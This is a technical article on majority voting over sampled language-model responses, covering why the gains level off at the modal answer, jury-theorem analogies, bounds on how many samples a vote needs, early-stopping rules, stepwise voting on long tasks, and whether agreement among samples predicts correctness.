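The effective number limits how well we can estimate a model's average accuracy. If we pick one question from the invented benchmark and draw 10,000 responses, we learn almost exactly whether its success rate is 0.9 or 0.3, but neither is near the average of 0.6. Further responses don't help, because the uncertainty comes from which question we happened to pick. One response to each of ten questions would be more informative. With r at 0.4, drawing 256 responses to each of 500 questions gives about as much information as 1,240 independent responses, even though there are 128,000 of them. Evaluators who want to know how a model does on questions of a certain kind should therefore add questions.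 (If they only care about those 500 questions, more responses do keep sharpening the estimate.)

Each vote is on a single question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect it. For example, on a question with two possible answers where each sample is right 60% of the time, a vote over 31 samples is right 87.2% of the time. The relevant correlation is the one within a question. At 0.0007, the 256 responses are still equivalent to 217 independent ones, and no number of responses would be equivalent to more than about 1,400.

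### Correlated samples as an explanation of the plateau

Some researchers nevertheless use the effective number to explain why the gains from voting level off. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare sampled responses to copies of a radio signal that reach a receiver by different paths. Similar copies help the receiver less. They measured a correlation of about 0.59 between responses from the open model Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K. By the formula, 32 responses are then worth 1.67 independent ones, close to the cap of 1.71. They conclude that responses beyond the eighth add little independent evidence to the vote.

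Qwen's 32 responses can't literally be worth 1.67 voters, because the vote over them was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the average response. Two independent voters who settle ties with a coin toss are exactly as accurate as one, since p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p, so a vote worth fewer than two voters would be no more accurate than a single response.

Yu and colleagues also report results that support a better explanation. They compared the accuracy of 32-vote majorities with two calculations. One assumes that every response to every question has the same probability of being right. The other lets that probability differ between questions but keeps the responses to each question independent.

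| Model | Actual accuracy of 32 votes | Same success rate on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 20.6% |

The calculation with varying success rates came within 1.5 points of the actual accuracy for all three models. Samples that are independent on each question can therefore produce the plateau, as long as there are some questions the model usually gets wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the responses to a question are sampled independently and that their correlation measures how much accuracy varies between questions.

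Their practical claim survives, since it doesn't depend on this explanation. Gains do end early, and a small trial can help to find where. From four responses per question, their rule chose to use between four and ten votes, and accuracy was 96% to 103% of what 32 votes achieved in the five cases they tested. (They count a vote as correct only if more than half of the responses are, or half the time in a tie, so this is a stricter test than a plurality vote.)

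They also tried to reduce the correlation by giving the model eight differently structured prompts for the same question. The correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average across all 60, but the vote's accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes for the worse. This is only weak evidence that correlation wasn't what limited the vote's accuracy, because the reduction was small and the new prompts also changed how accurate each response was.

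### Jurors who share the same evidence

Jury theory has its own explanation of why the accuracy of a majority of independent votes can level off below certainty. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Under Condorcet's theorem, a large enough jury would almost certainly still reach the right verdict. That would make sense if each new juror brought new evidence, but jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, so even a large jury can be misled by the hair.

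In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. If you know that the defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, you will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well. Condorcet's premise that the votes are independent given the truth rules out this inference.

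The competence premise also changes, so that each juror is more than half likely to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer is wrong if the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time, one juror is right 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A majority of five is right 77% of the time, and no jury gets above 90%. Under Condorcet's premises, the accuracy of a majority of voters who are each right 66% of the time would approach 100% as the jury grew.

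Earlier models made jurors dependent through opinion leaders or shared schools of thought. Dietrich and List point out that in those models the probability that the majority is right usually still approaches 1 as the jury grows, only more slowly, unless the votes are too highly correlated. When jurors share the same evidence, that probability approaches a limit below 1, which adding jurors can't raise.

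This is the closest classical match to repeated sampling, although Dietrich and List don't discuss language models. The prompt and the model's weights take the place of the evidence. The responses vary randomly in how they use this evidence, and voting removes that variation. Dietrich and List (2002), in an earlier version of the paper, note that jurors can notice different parts of the evidence, provided that everything they use comes from a common pool. Similarly, sampled chains of reasoning may draw on different facts that the model has learned, but none can use a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the weights.

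The match is imperfect because the jurors tend towards the best reading of the evidence, while the samples tend towards the model's modal answer, which can be a poor reading of a clear question. If most of a model's attempts at the pencil problem leave out Maya's brother, the error comes from the model rather than the question. A vote over samples can therefore fail where a competent jury with the same information would not.

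Dietrich and List also show that even a unanimous jury may fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence is right 90% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, a unanimous guilty verdict from a thousand jurors leaves a 10% chance that the defendant is innocent. *Jury theorems*, which examines the classical results under revised premises, describes the claim that huge groups are infallible as incorrect "in almost all real applications".

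### Votes from a single chain of reasoning

Votes are truly dependent when one answer affects another, for example when the model reads its earlier responses before it writes the next. They are also dependent when several answers come from the same unfinished chain of reasoning. Some methods for saving tokens interrupt such a chain at intervals, ask the model for its current answer, and stop once several successive answers agree.

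Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on 500 competition mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They generated three chains per problem, asked for an answer every 64 tokens, and looked for the first point at which three answers in a row agreed and none contained a hedge such as "wait". This happened in 1,477 of the 1,500 chains. The agreed answer was right 50.5% of the time, but the same chains were right 90.7% of the time when left to finish. On one problem the model gave ten consecutive answers of 37 before reaching the correct answer, 46.

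Requiring more agreement helped less than it would have if the votes were independent. Mo and colleagues tested a rule that stops a chain once a set number of consecutive answers agree, using two models and three benchmarks. Requiring 12 answers saved 32% of the tokens, but in 10.6% of the cases where the rule stopped, the chain would later have abandoned the agreed answer. That share was 7.0% with 24 answers and 7.2% with 30. Of the 216 such cases with 12 answers, 155 stopped on a wrong answer that the chain would have corrected, 16 saved a right answer that the chain would have lost, and 45 stopped on a wrong answer that the chain would have replaced with another wrong one. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met any of the three combined targets for accuracy and token savings that they had set in advance.

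Mo and colleagues explain this by noting that each answer relies on nearly all of the same text as the one before, so a mistake in that text makes the answers wrong together. Unlike in repeated sampling, this correlation is within a single question, so it limits how accurate the vote can be. In the extreme case, every answer follows from the same early step. If that step is right 60% of the time, 31 answers will all agree but still be right only 60% of the time. A majority vote of 31 independent answers, each right 60% of the time, would be right 87.2% of the time.

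The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from dependence, because the chains were also unfinished and the model often had no settled answer to give. When Mo and colleagues asked for an answer at the same point in two different wordings, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% in the last third. They did not vary the degree of dependence directly, which would separate the two causes.

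## Why the gains from more votes stop

As the number of independent samples grows, a majority vote becomes more likely to return the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the fraction of questions for which the most probable answer is correct. On the other questions, extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

### The vote converges to the modal answer

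Take one question and keep the model, prompt and settings fixed. Let p₁ be the probability of the modal answer, p₂ the probability of the runner-up, and Δ = p₁ − p₂ the gap between them. If the gap isn't zero, a vote over enough samples almost certainly returns the modal answer, for these reasons:

1. The fraction of samples that give a particular answer gets closer to that answer's probability as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the fraction is off by ε or more to at most 2 exp(−2nε²), which shrinks towards zero.
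2. Suppose every fraction is off by less than Δ/2. The modal answer then has a fraction above p₁ − Δ/2, and every other answer has one below p₂ + Δ/2. These two limits are the same number, halfway between p₁ and p₂, so the modal answer has the most votes.
3. A model with a limit on the length of its responses can give only finitely many answers. By the first step, the chance that any of their fractions is off by Δ/2 or more goes to zero, so the chance that the vote returns the modal answer goes to 1.

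Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, give a proof along these lines, and Bay and Yearick derive the same result from the law of large numbers. The correct answer plays no part in the argument. If the modal answer is correct, the vote's accuracy on the question goes to 1, and if it is wrong, the accuracy goes to 0. (If two answers are exactly tied for the highest probability, the vote keeps switching between them, and it is right half the time if one of them is correct.)

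As the number of samples grows, majority-vote accuracy on a benchmark approaches the fraction of questions whose modal (most probable) answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. More samples can't raise it, but a different prompt, temperature or model can, because the ceiling depends on the answer distributions.

In an invented benchmark, each question has two possible answers. A single sample from the model is right 60% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 30%. The table shows the percentage of majority votes that are correct. Its last column shows coverage on the harder questions, which is the chance that at least one sample is correct.

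| Samples | Vote, easier questions | Vote, harder questions | Vote, whole benchmark | Coverage, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 57.3 | 92.2 |
| 11 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 60.1 | 99.6 |
| 31 | 87.2 | 12.8 | 64.9 | over 99.9 |
| 101 | 97.9 | 2.1 | 69.2 | over 99.9 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 70 | 100 |

The benchmark score rises smoothly towards 70% and gives no sign that the vote is getting worse on almost a third of the questions.

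### When more samples make the vote worse

If the correct answer to a question has probability c, the coverage of n samples (the chance that at least one is correct) is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows for any c above zero. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the pool more likely to contain the right answer but the vote less likely to return it. Bay and Yearick call this anti-scaling.

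Anti-scaling can make a benchmark score rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, again with two possible answers. One sample scores 81.0% on average. The vote peaks at 87.6% with seven samples, falls to 83.1% with 101, and approaches 80%, which is worse than a single sample. Accuracy on the easy questions reaches its limit almost immediately, while accuracy on the hard ones declines slowly because the two answers are nearly equally likely. Bay and Yearick report that Lingjiao Chen and colleagues (2024) found such rises and falls in real voting systems and traced them to the mixture of easy and hard questions.

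This also affects how people should test a voting system. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that if the most common answer is correct on most test questions, overall results can improve with more samples, hiding a group of questions on which the wrong answer is becoming more stable.

Komiyama and colleagues published counts that show both effects on real questions. They collected 85 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to each of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). This is a school competition in which every answer is a whole number no greater than 999. These are five of the hardest problems for the model:

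| Problem | Correct responses out of 85 | Correct answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 36 | 248 | 248 |
| 13 | 17 | 204 | 204 |
| 30 | 14 | 240 | 188 |
| 14 | 3 | 60 | 74 |
| 15 | 0 | 735 | 147 |

On problem 13 the model is right only one time in five, but its wrong answers are scattered, so a large vote returns the correct one. On problem 30 it is right almost as often, but the wrong answer 188 is more common than the correct answer, 240. If the true probability of a correct answer there is 14 in 85, ten samples include one about 84% of the time, but a large enough vote never returns it. Voting was right on 27 of the 30 problems, and at least one sample was right on 29.

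A very weak external verifier could sometimes help. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, most often answered problem 22 with 60671, which can't be right because AIME answers have at most three digits. The correct answer, 237, made up 28% of its responses. Throwing out impossible answers before the vote would have removed 60671, and 237 might then have won.

### How many samples the vote needs

The speed of convergence depends mainly on the gap between the top two answers. We can derive a bound with Chernoff's method, a standard technique for rare events. (The derivation applies the method directly and does not come from a paper on voting.)

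Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of votes for the modal answer and the runner-up, and pick any number z above 1. Then z^(N₂ − N₁) is at least 1 if the runner-up ties or wins and positive otherwise, so the chance that the runner-up ties or wins is at most the average value of z^(N₂ − N₁).

Each new sample multiplies this quantity by z with probability p₂, by 1/z with probability p₁, and by 1 the rest of the time. Because the samples are independent, its average after n samples is

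(1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₂z + p₁/z)ⁿ.

The choice of z that makes this smallest is √(p₁/p₂). Both p₂z and p₁/z then equal √(p₁p₂), and the bound becomes

P(runner-up ties or beats the modal answer) ≤ (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ⁿ.

If the modal answer has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.1, 13 samples bring the bound below 5%. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35, that takes 476 samples. The bound is conservative. An exact calculation gives eight samples for the first case, and a normal approximation gives about 220 for the second. With several rivals, adding their individual bounds gives an overall bound.

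Since (√p₁ − √p₂)² equals Δ²/(√p₁ + √p₂)², the required number of samples grows roughly with 1/Δ². Halving the gap Δ takes about four times as many samples. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the number of samples their adaptive voting method needs depends on the gap in the same way, and note that no method with a fixed error rate can improve on this dependence.

With a verifier, one correct sample is enough. If the correct answer has probability 0.45, six samples contain it more than 95% of the time, while a vote needs about 220 samples to be that reliable against a rival answer at 0.35. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a formal comparison of the two methods, which found that the number of samples needed depends quadratically on the answer gap for voting and linearly for best-of-n with a verifier.

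Most of the gain from voting therefore comes early. A few samples are enough to settle questions where the most likely answer is far ahead of the second most likely. After that, the score can change only on questions where the two are close. These may need hundreds of samples, and settling them can raise or lower the score.

Bay and Yearick offer a different rule of thumb, based on the effective number of answers, 1/Σ p(a)². This equals k if k answers are equally likely and is smaller if a few answers dominate. The median was about 13 in their data from a small Llama model, and they suggest that a vote needs a small multiple of that number of samples. The rule can be misleading for individual questions. If four answers have probabilities 0.45, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10, the effective number is 2.9, but a vote needs hundreds of samples to separate the top two. If one answer has probability 0.30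 and ten others have 0.07 each, the effective number is 7.2, but the bounds for the ten rivals sum to less than 5% after 64 samples.

### Measured gaps between the vote and coverage

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from language models. Coverage kept growing over several orders of magnitude, but the accuracy of majority voting and reward models levelled off after several hundred samples. Bay and Yearick re-analysed the released data and point out that the paper reported this pattern without explaining it. The modal ceiling explains the plateau for voting, while a reward model is limited by how well it ranks the answers.

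Bay and Yearick measured the gap in two sets of data, both from models that are now old and weak. The scores are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Samples per question | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 256 | 27 | 45 | 88 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | – | 87 | 100 |

Voting raised the smaller model's score by 18 points, and nearly all of that gain came from the first 64 samples. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept rising, so for 43% of the problems a correct answer was sampled but lost the vote. On GSM8K, this happened on about one problem in eight.

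Coverage overstates what a model can do, however. A lucky guess counts as much as a sound solution, and 20 random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 99.7% of the time. Accuracy can also match coverage only with a perfect verifier, and a reward model or a finite set of tests can accept wrong answers.

Coverage rises slowly across a benchmark because the questions still unsolved after many samples are the ones the model rarely gets right. Bay and Yearick model this by assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The fraction of unsolved questions then falls roughly as n^(−α), where a small α means many questions are very hard. If α is one half, halving that fraction takes four times as many samples.

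Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, most of them released in 2025, and collected at least 80 responses to every question. For five of these models, the table shows the average score of a single response and the estimated score of a vote over unlimited responses, both in percent. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

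| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 → 90.0 | 64.2 → 72.2 | 92.8 → 96.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 → 83.3 | 65.8 → 72.7 | 87.8 → 94.4 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 60.0 → 73.3 | 58.4 → 62.6 | 93.8 → 95.6 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7 → 80.0 | 67.0 → 70.7 | 94.7 → 95.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8 → 90.0 | 72.0 → 73.2 | 95.4 → 96.0 |

Voting still helps reasoning models, and on hard mathematics it can help a lot. The Qwen model had the best single responses on all three benchmarks and gained little, while GPT-OSS-20B started 11 points lower on AIME 2025 and reached the same ceiling. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points, and 80 responses can't reliably identify the model's most likely answer when two answers are almost equally likely. Komiyama and colleagues also removed responses from which they could extract no answer,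 which favours the weaker models.

They also compared ways to choose among five responses from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025. A random choice scored 76.3%, voting scored 85.4%, and a selector that always picks a correct answer if there is one scored 91.0%. Voting over five samples thus closed more than half of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. Three reward models scored about 80%. Having GPT-OSS-20B compare the responses in pairs gave 82.9%, within the margin of error of the vote.

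Loo reported even earlier plateaus for Gemini 2.5 models. On competition mathematics, the larger model gained 1.6 points with 15 responses per question, but it had already gained 1.2 with three. The smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, improved until about ten responses and got slightly worse beyond 15.

Loo attributes the decline to extra responses adding occasional errors to a pool that was already good. That can't explain a decline in a plain vote over independent samples, because more votes outweigh occasional errors. Questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong could cause such a decline. So could the second model that chose the answer in Loo's procedure, if it handles long lists of responses badly. The decline could also be chance, since Flash-Lite was tested on only 250 questions, which makes each question worth 0.4 points.

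### Stopping when the samples agree

Drawing the same number of samples for every question is wasteful because the vote settles much sooner on some questions than on others. If the first few samples agree, a program can stop early and use the remaining samples on questions where the answers are split.

The safest rule stops only when the remaining votes can't change the result. Suppose the budget is 40 samples and one answer has 21 votes. At most 19 votes remain, so no other answer can catch up, including one that has not appeared yet. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves the general condition for stopping, which is that the leader must be ahead of every rival by at least the number of votes left, or by one more if the rival would win a tie. This rule always gives the same answer as the full vote, but it saves at most about half of the samples, even if they all agree.

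Rules that accept some risk can stop much sooner. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced an early one in 2023. It estimates the probability that the current leader is the modal answer and stops sampling once that probability passes a threshold. Loo credits it with using up to 7.9 times fewer samples while losing less than 0.1% in accuracy.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a 95% threshold on such an estimate does not guarantee that the leader is the mode 95% of the time, because the estimate assumes a prior in which all possible answer distributions are equally likely. The paper contrasts this with PPR-1v1, a rule that keeps a running confidence interval for the leader's probability. That interval remains valid however often the program checks it, so the user can set an upper limit on the chance of returning something other than the mode.

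Guarantees can also differ in what they certify. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* describes one method that certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, and another that certifies that it is the single most probable answer. On a hard question, a model might give the correct answer 30% of the time and scatter the rest of its samples among many wrong answers. We can then never certify that the correct answer has a majority, however many samples we draw, but we can certify that it is the most probable.

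#### The stopping rule in Best-of-∞

Komiyama and colleagues use a Bayes factor, a number that measures how strongly the votes favour the hypothesis that the current leader is the true mode. They approximate it as

BF = s · P / (1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers so far and P is the estimated probability that the leader is the mode. The program draws a sample, updates the Bayes factor, and repeats until the factor reaches a threshold B or the number of samples reaches a maximum.

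The program estimates P by using the votes to generate 1,000 plausible answer distributions and counting how often the leader is the most probable answer. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Each answer that has appeared has a weight equal to its votes plus one. An extra weight of 0.3 represents answers that have not appeared yet, so the method doesn't need a list of possible answers.

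The formula gives a Bayes factor of about 14 after one sample, 37 after two matching samples, and 89 after three. If two samples agree and a third differs, the factor is only about 4. With a threshold of 50, the program would stop after three matching answers but continue after a 2–1 split. With a threshold of 10, it would accept the first answer every time.

Komiyama and colleagues tested thresholds from 2 upwards with a maximum of 100 samples. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, adaptive sampling with an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. Token savings were smaller, because the method stops early mainly on easy questions, which tend to have short responses. The method did at least as well as the rule from 2023 in all their comparisons.

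The early-stopping method provably returns the modal answer with probability 1 as the threshold and the maximum number of samples grow without limit. Its accuracy is therefore limited to the share of problems where the modal answer is correct, and stopping early only reduces the number of samples needed to reach that limit. On problem 15 of AIME 2025, none of 85 responses was correct, so a vote that stopped with high confidence would still be wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* makes the general point that a confident vote certifies agreement with the mode, not correctness.

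Komiyama and colleagues simulated a program that uses a perfect verifier to stop at the first correct response. It drew at most five samples per question, about 1.6 on average, and scored at least 90% on AIME 2025, the score GPT-OSS-20B reaches by majority vote over unlimited samples.

When the total number of samples is fixed, it may not be best to use the most on questions where the vote is closest. The PAC-Bayes paper works out how to divide samples among questions, assuming we know how quickly each one converges. It approximates the error on a question after b samples by A · exp(−sb), where s is the speed of convergence, so one more sample reduces the error by about A · s · exp(−sb). The best allocation keeps sampling each question only while this gain exceeds a threshold shared by all questions. The gain on easy questions soon falls below the threshold because their error is already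 tiny. On nearly tied questions, the gain may never reach it, because s is so small that each sample barely reduces the error. A rule that samples until it is confident uses its maximum number of samples on these nearly tied questions.

### A vote at every step of a long task

Voting works best when the model's most common answer is almost always correct, and splitting a hard task into easy steps is one way to achieve this. Splitting matters most for long tasks, because small error rates compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 1,000 independent steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. Voting on whole solutions would be useless there because the samples would almost never include a correct one, but voting on each step can correct mistakes before they affect later steps.

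Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. In earlier experiments, reasoning models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

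The MAKER system makes a separate call to the model for each move. Each call includes only what that move requires, so the prompt doesn't grow with the length of the solution. The system samples answers until one has k more votes than any other, then applies that move. It also uses evidence from outside the vote, discarding responses with warning signs such as a broken output format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have made a mistake in its reasoning.

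To calculate how often this procedure picks a wrong move, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all errors are the same wrong answer. The correct answer has probability p and the wrong one 1 − p. Consider any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins by k. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, and its probability is smaller by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. This factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, so the odds of a correct result are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and

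P(correct move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.99, the odds that a step is correct are 99^k to 1. A step fails about one time in a million with k = 3 and about one time in a hundred million with k = 4. Over the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, increasing the required lead from k = 3 to k = 4 raises the chance of a perfect solution from 34% to 99%. A standard formula for this kind of race gives an average of only about 4.1 samples per step for k = 4.

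Meyerson and colleagues report that MAKER completed the puzzle with no errors, and that small models without extended reasoning were good enough. They concede that a short program could solve the puzzle, but say they chose it to test whether a model can carry out a very long task reliably. Their experiment tests only execution, because they assume someone has already divided the task into steps.

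The method's stated condition is that the correct answer must be the most probable one at every step, so a single difficult step can decide the outcome. If the model is right 60% of the time on one step and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of four votes gives the correct move only 84% of the time. Reducing the failure rate on that step to one in a hundred million would take a lead of 46. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a larger lead makes things worse. The correct move then wins 23% of the time with a lead of three and 1.7% with a lead of ten.

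*LEAD* (2026) found steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which pieces of two colours have to swap sides, where the model kept making the same mistake. Voting until one move led by three votes settled on the wrong move, and more votes did not help. The paper's method, which has the model look several moves ahead, did better than step-by-step voting at the puzzle sizes where voting failed.

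## When agreement is evidence that an answer is correct

In Checkers Jumping, the model repeated one wrong move so often that it won the vote, and the votes looked the same as on an easy step. Without an answer key, we can see only the votes. How much we should trust strong agreement therefore depends on how often samples also agree strongly when the answer is wrong.

### Agreement and Bayes' rule

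Bayes' rule tells us how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, where 7 to 1 means seven chances of being right for every chance of being wrong:

odds after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement | right) / P(agreement | wrong).

The ratio at the end compares how often strong agreement occurs when the winning answer is right with how often it occurs when that answer is wrong. If the ratio is 1, agreement is no evidence of whether the winning answer is right.

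Take 100 invented questions with ten samples each, and call agreement strong when at least eight samples match.

| Questions | Answer distribution | Expected number with strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | The right answer has probability 0.9 | 65.1 |
| 10 | One wrong answer has 0.9, the right answer 0.1 | 9.3 |
| 20 | Ten answers, one of them right, have 0.1 each | almost none |

Strong agreement occurs on about 74.4 questions, and the agreed answer is right on 65.1 of them, or 87.5%.

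Bayes' rule gives the same result. The vote is right on about 72 of the 100 questions (the 70, plus about two of the scattered ones by luck), so the odds that it is right are 72 to 28 before we consider agreement. Strong agreement occurs on about 90% of the questions where the vote is right and 33% of those where it is wrong. It is therefore 2.7 times as likely when the vote is right, which raises the odds to about 7 to 1.

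Drawing another thousand samples per question would leave the figure at 87.5%. We would know almost exactly that the model gives the leading answer with probability 0.9, and all 80 questions with a dominant answer would show strong agreement, but 70 of those answers would still be right and 10 wrong. More samples can't separate the two groups because the votes split in the same proportions in both. Dietrich and List's unanimous jury of a thousand has the same problem when the evidence may be misleading.

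Agreement would be far stronger evidence if Condorcet's premises held on every question. If each sample were known to have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, an 8–2 split would give odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and an 80–20 split would give odds of more than 30 billion to 1. But this calculation assumes that the model is more likely than not to answer the question correctly, which is what we want to find out.

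The value of agreement therefore depends on the mix of questions. If a model's samples strongly agreed on the right answer to 40 questions and on a wrong answer to 40 others, an answer with strong agreement would have a 50% chance of being right. If the split were 79 right and 1 wrong, the chance would be almost 99%.

The vote share measures how often the model repeats an answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is right. A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time, and similarly for every other score. The vote share is close to calibrated in the example only because of the numbers chosen. If we lower the temperature towards zero, nearly all samples match and the vote share approaches 100% on every question, including those the model gets wrong.

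We need some questions with known answers to learn how well agreement predicts correctness for a particular model and kind of question. Checking 80 strongly agreed answers against a key would estimate the 87.5% to within about seven points. Checking more questions would narrow that range, but drawing more samples for the same questions would not.

### Why voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

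Bahuguna tested voting on a much less favourable mix of questions, using GPQA Diamond and two small models without a separate reasoning mode, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each question, Bahuguna compared the chance that a single response is right with the chance that a vote over 64 responses is right. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

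Both results can hold because the losses are small and common, while the gains are large and rare. Here is an invented benchmark of 100 questions, with a vote large enough to return the modal answer every time:

| Questions | One response is right | The vote is right | Change in expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with a wrong answer in the lead | 15% | 0% | −9 |
| 20 with the right answer in the lead | 50% | 100% | +10 |
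| 20 that the model always gets right | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Voting makes 60% of these questions worse, but the score goes from 39 to 40.

Voting can lower accuracy on a question by no more than the accuracy of a single response. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability below one half, so the loss is always under 50 points. If the most likely answer is right on a four-option question, its probability may be only slightly above one quarter, so voting can gain almost 75 points. Bahuguna's data fit these limits. The largest loss was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gain was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

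The headline percentages count a one-point loss the same as a 47-point loss, so they make voting look more harmful than it is. Llama's single responses were also barely better than guessing. If a model's favourite option were unrelated to the correct answer, it would be wrong on three-quarters of four-option questions, and voting would hurt nearly all of those. Qwen's result is therefore more informative. It also held up when Bahuguna fixed the predictions in advance and tested them on 151 held-out questions, where voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 60.3% of them.

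Strong agreement was a poor guide to which votes were right. This table groups all 198 questions by the vote share of the winning answer:

| Vote share | Qwen: questions | Qwen: vote right | Llama: questions | Llama: vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

These figures give the ratio in Bayes' rule. For Qwen, 42% of the right votes and 22% of the wrong ones are in the top group, so strong agreement multiplies the odds of being right by 1.9. That raises the chance of being right from 37% to 52.5%, which is an improvement, but not enough to trust an answer. For Llama the ratio is about 0.9, so strong agreement is no evidence of correctness.

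Bahuguna regards it as an open problem that Llama's answers with the most agreement were the least accurate. This may be due to chance, since the highest-agreement group has only 35 questions. One more correct answer would have raised its accuracy to 31.4%, above that of the lowest-agreement group.

Bahuguna also used agreement to decide how many samples to draw. The rule takes eight responses, accepts the leading answer if it has at least 75% of them, and otherwise votes over 64. For Qwen it scored 36.8%, almost the same as always voting over 64, and none of 22 versions of the rule did noticeably better. The rule had little chance of doing better because it only chooses between a small vote and a large one, and both tend towards the model's most common answer. It did use fewer samples, about 40 per question instead of 64.

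### Vote share as a confidence score

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is a larger audit, covering 265,000 responses from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course had collected the responses for an assignment, drawing 50 for each question from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Ding measured the rank correlation between vote share and whether the vote was right, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

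These are results for GPQA Diamond, in percent:

| Model and prompt | Vote right, all questions | Questions with a vote share of at least 80% | Vote right on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct answer | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 52 | 59 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning first | 58 | 59 | 72 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 48 | 77 | 52 |

The largest model agreed with itself most often, but strong agreement raised its chance of being right the least, from 48% to 52%. This is because it also gave the same answer repeatedly on most of the questions it got wrong. When the mini model wrote out its reasoning first, it was right more often overall, and strong agreement raised its chance of being right by 14 percentage points.

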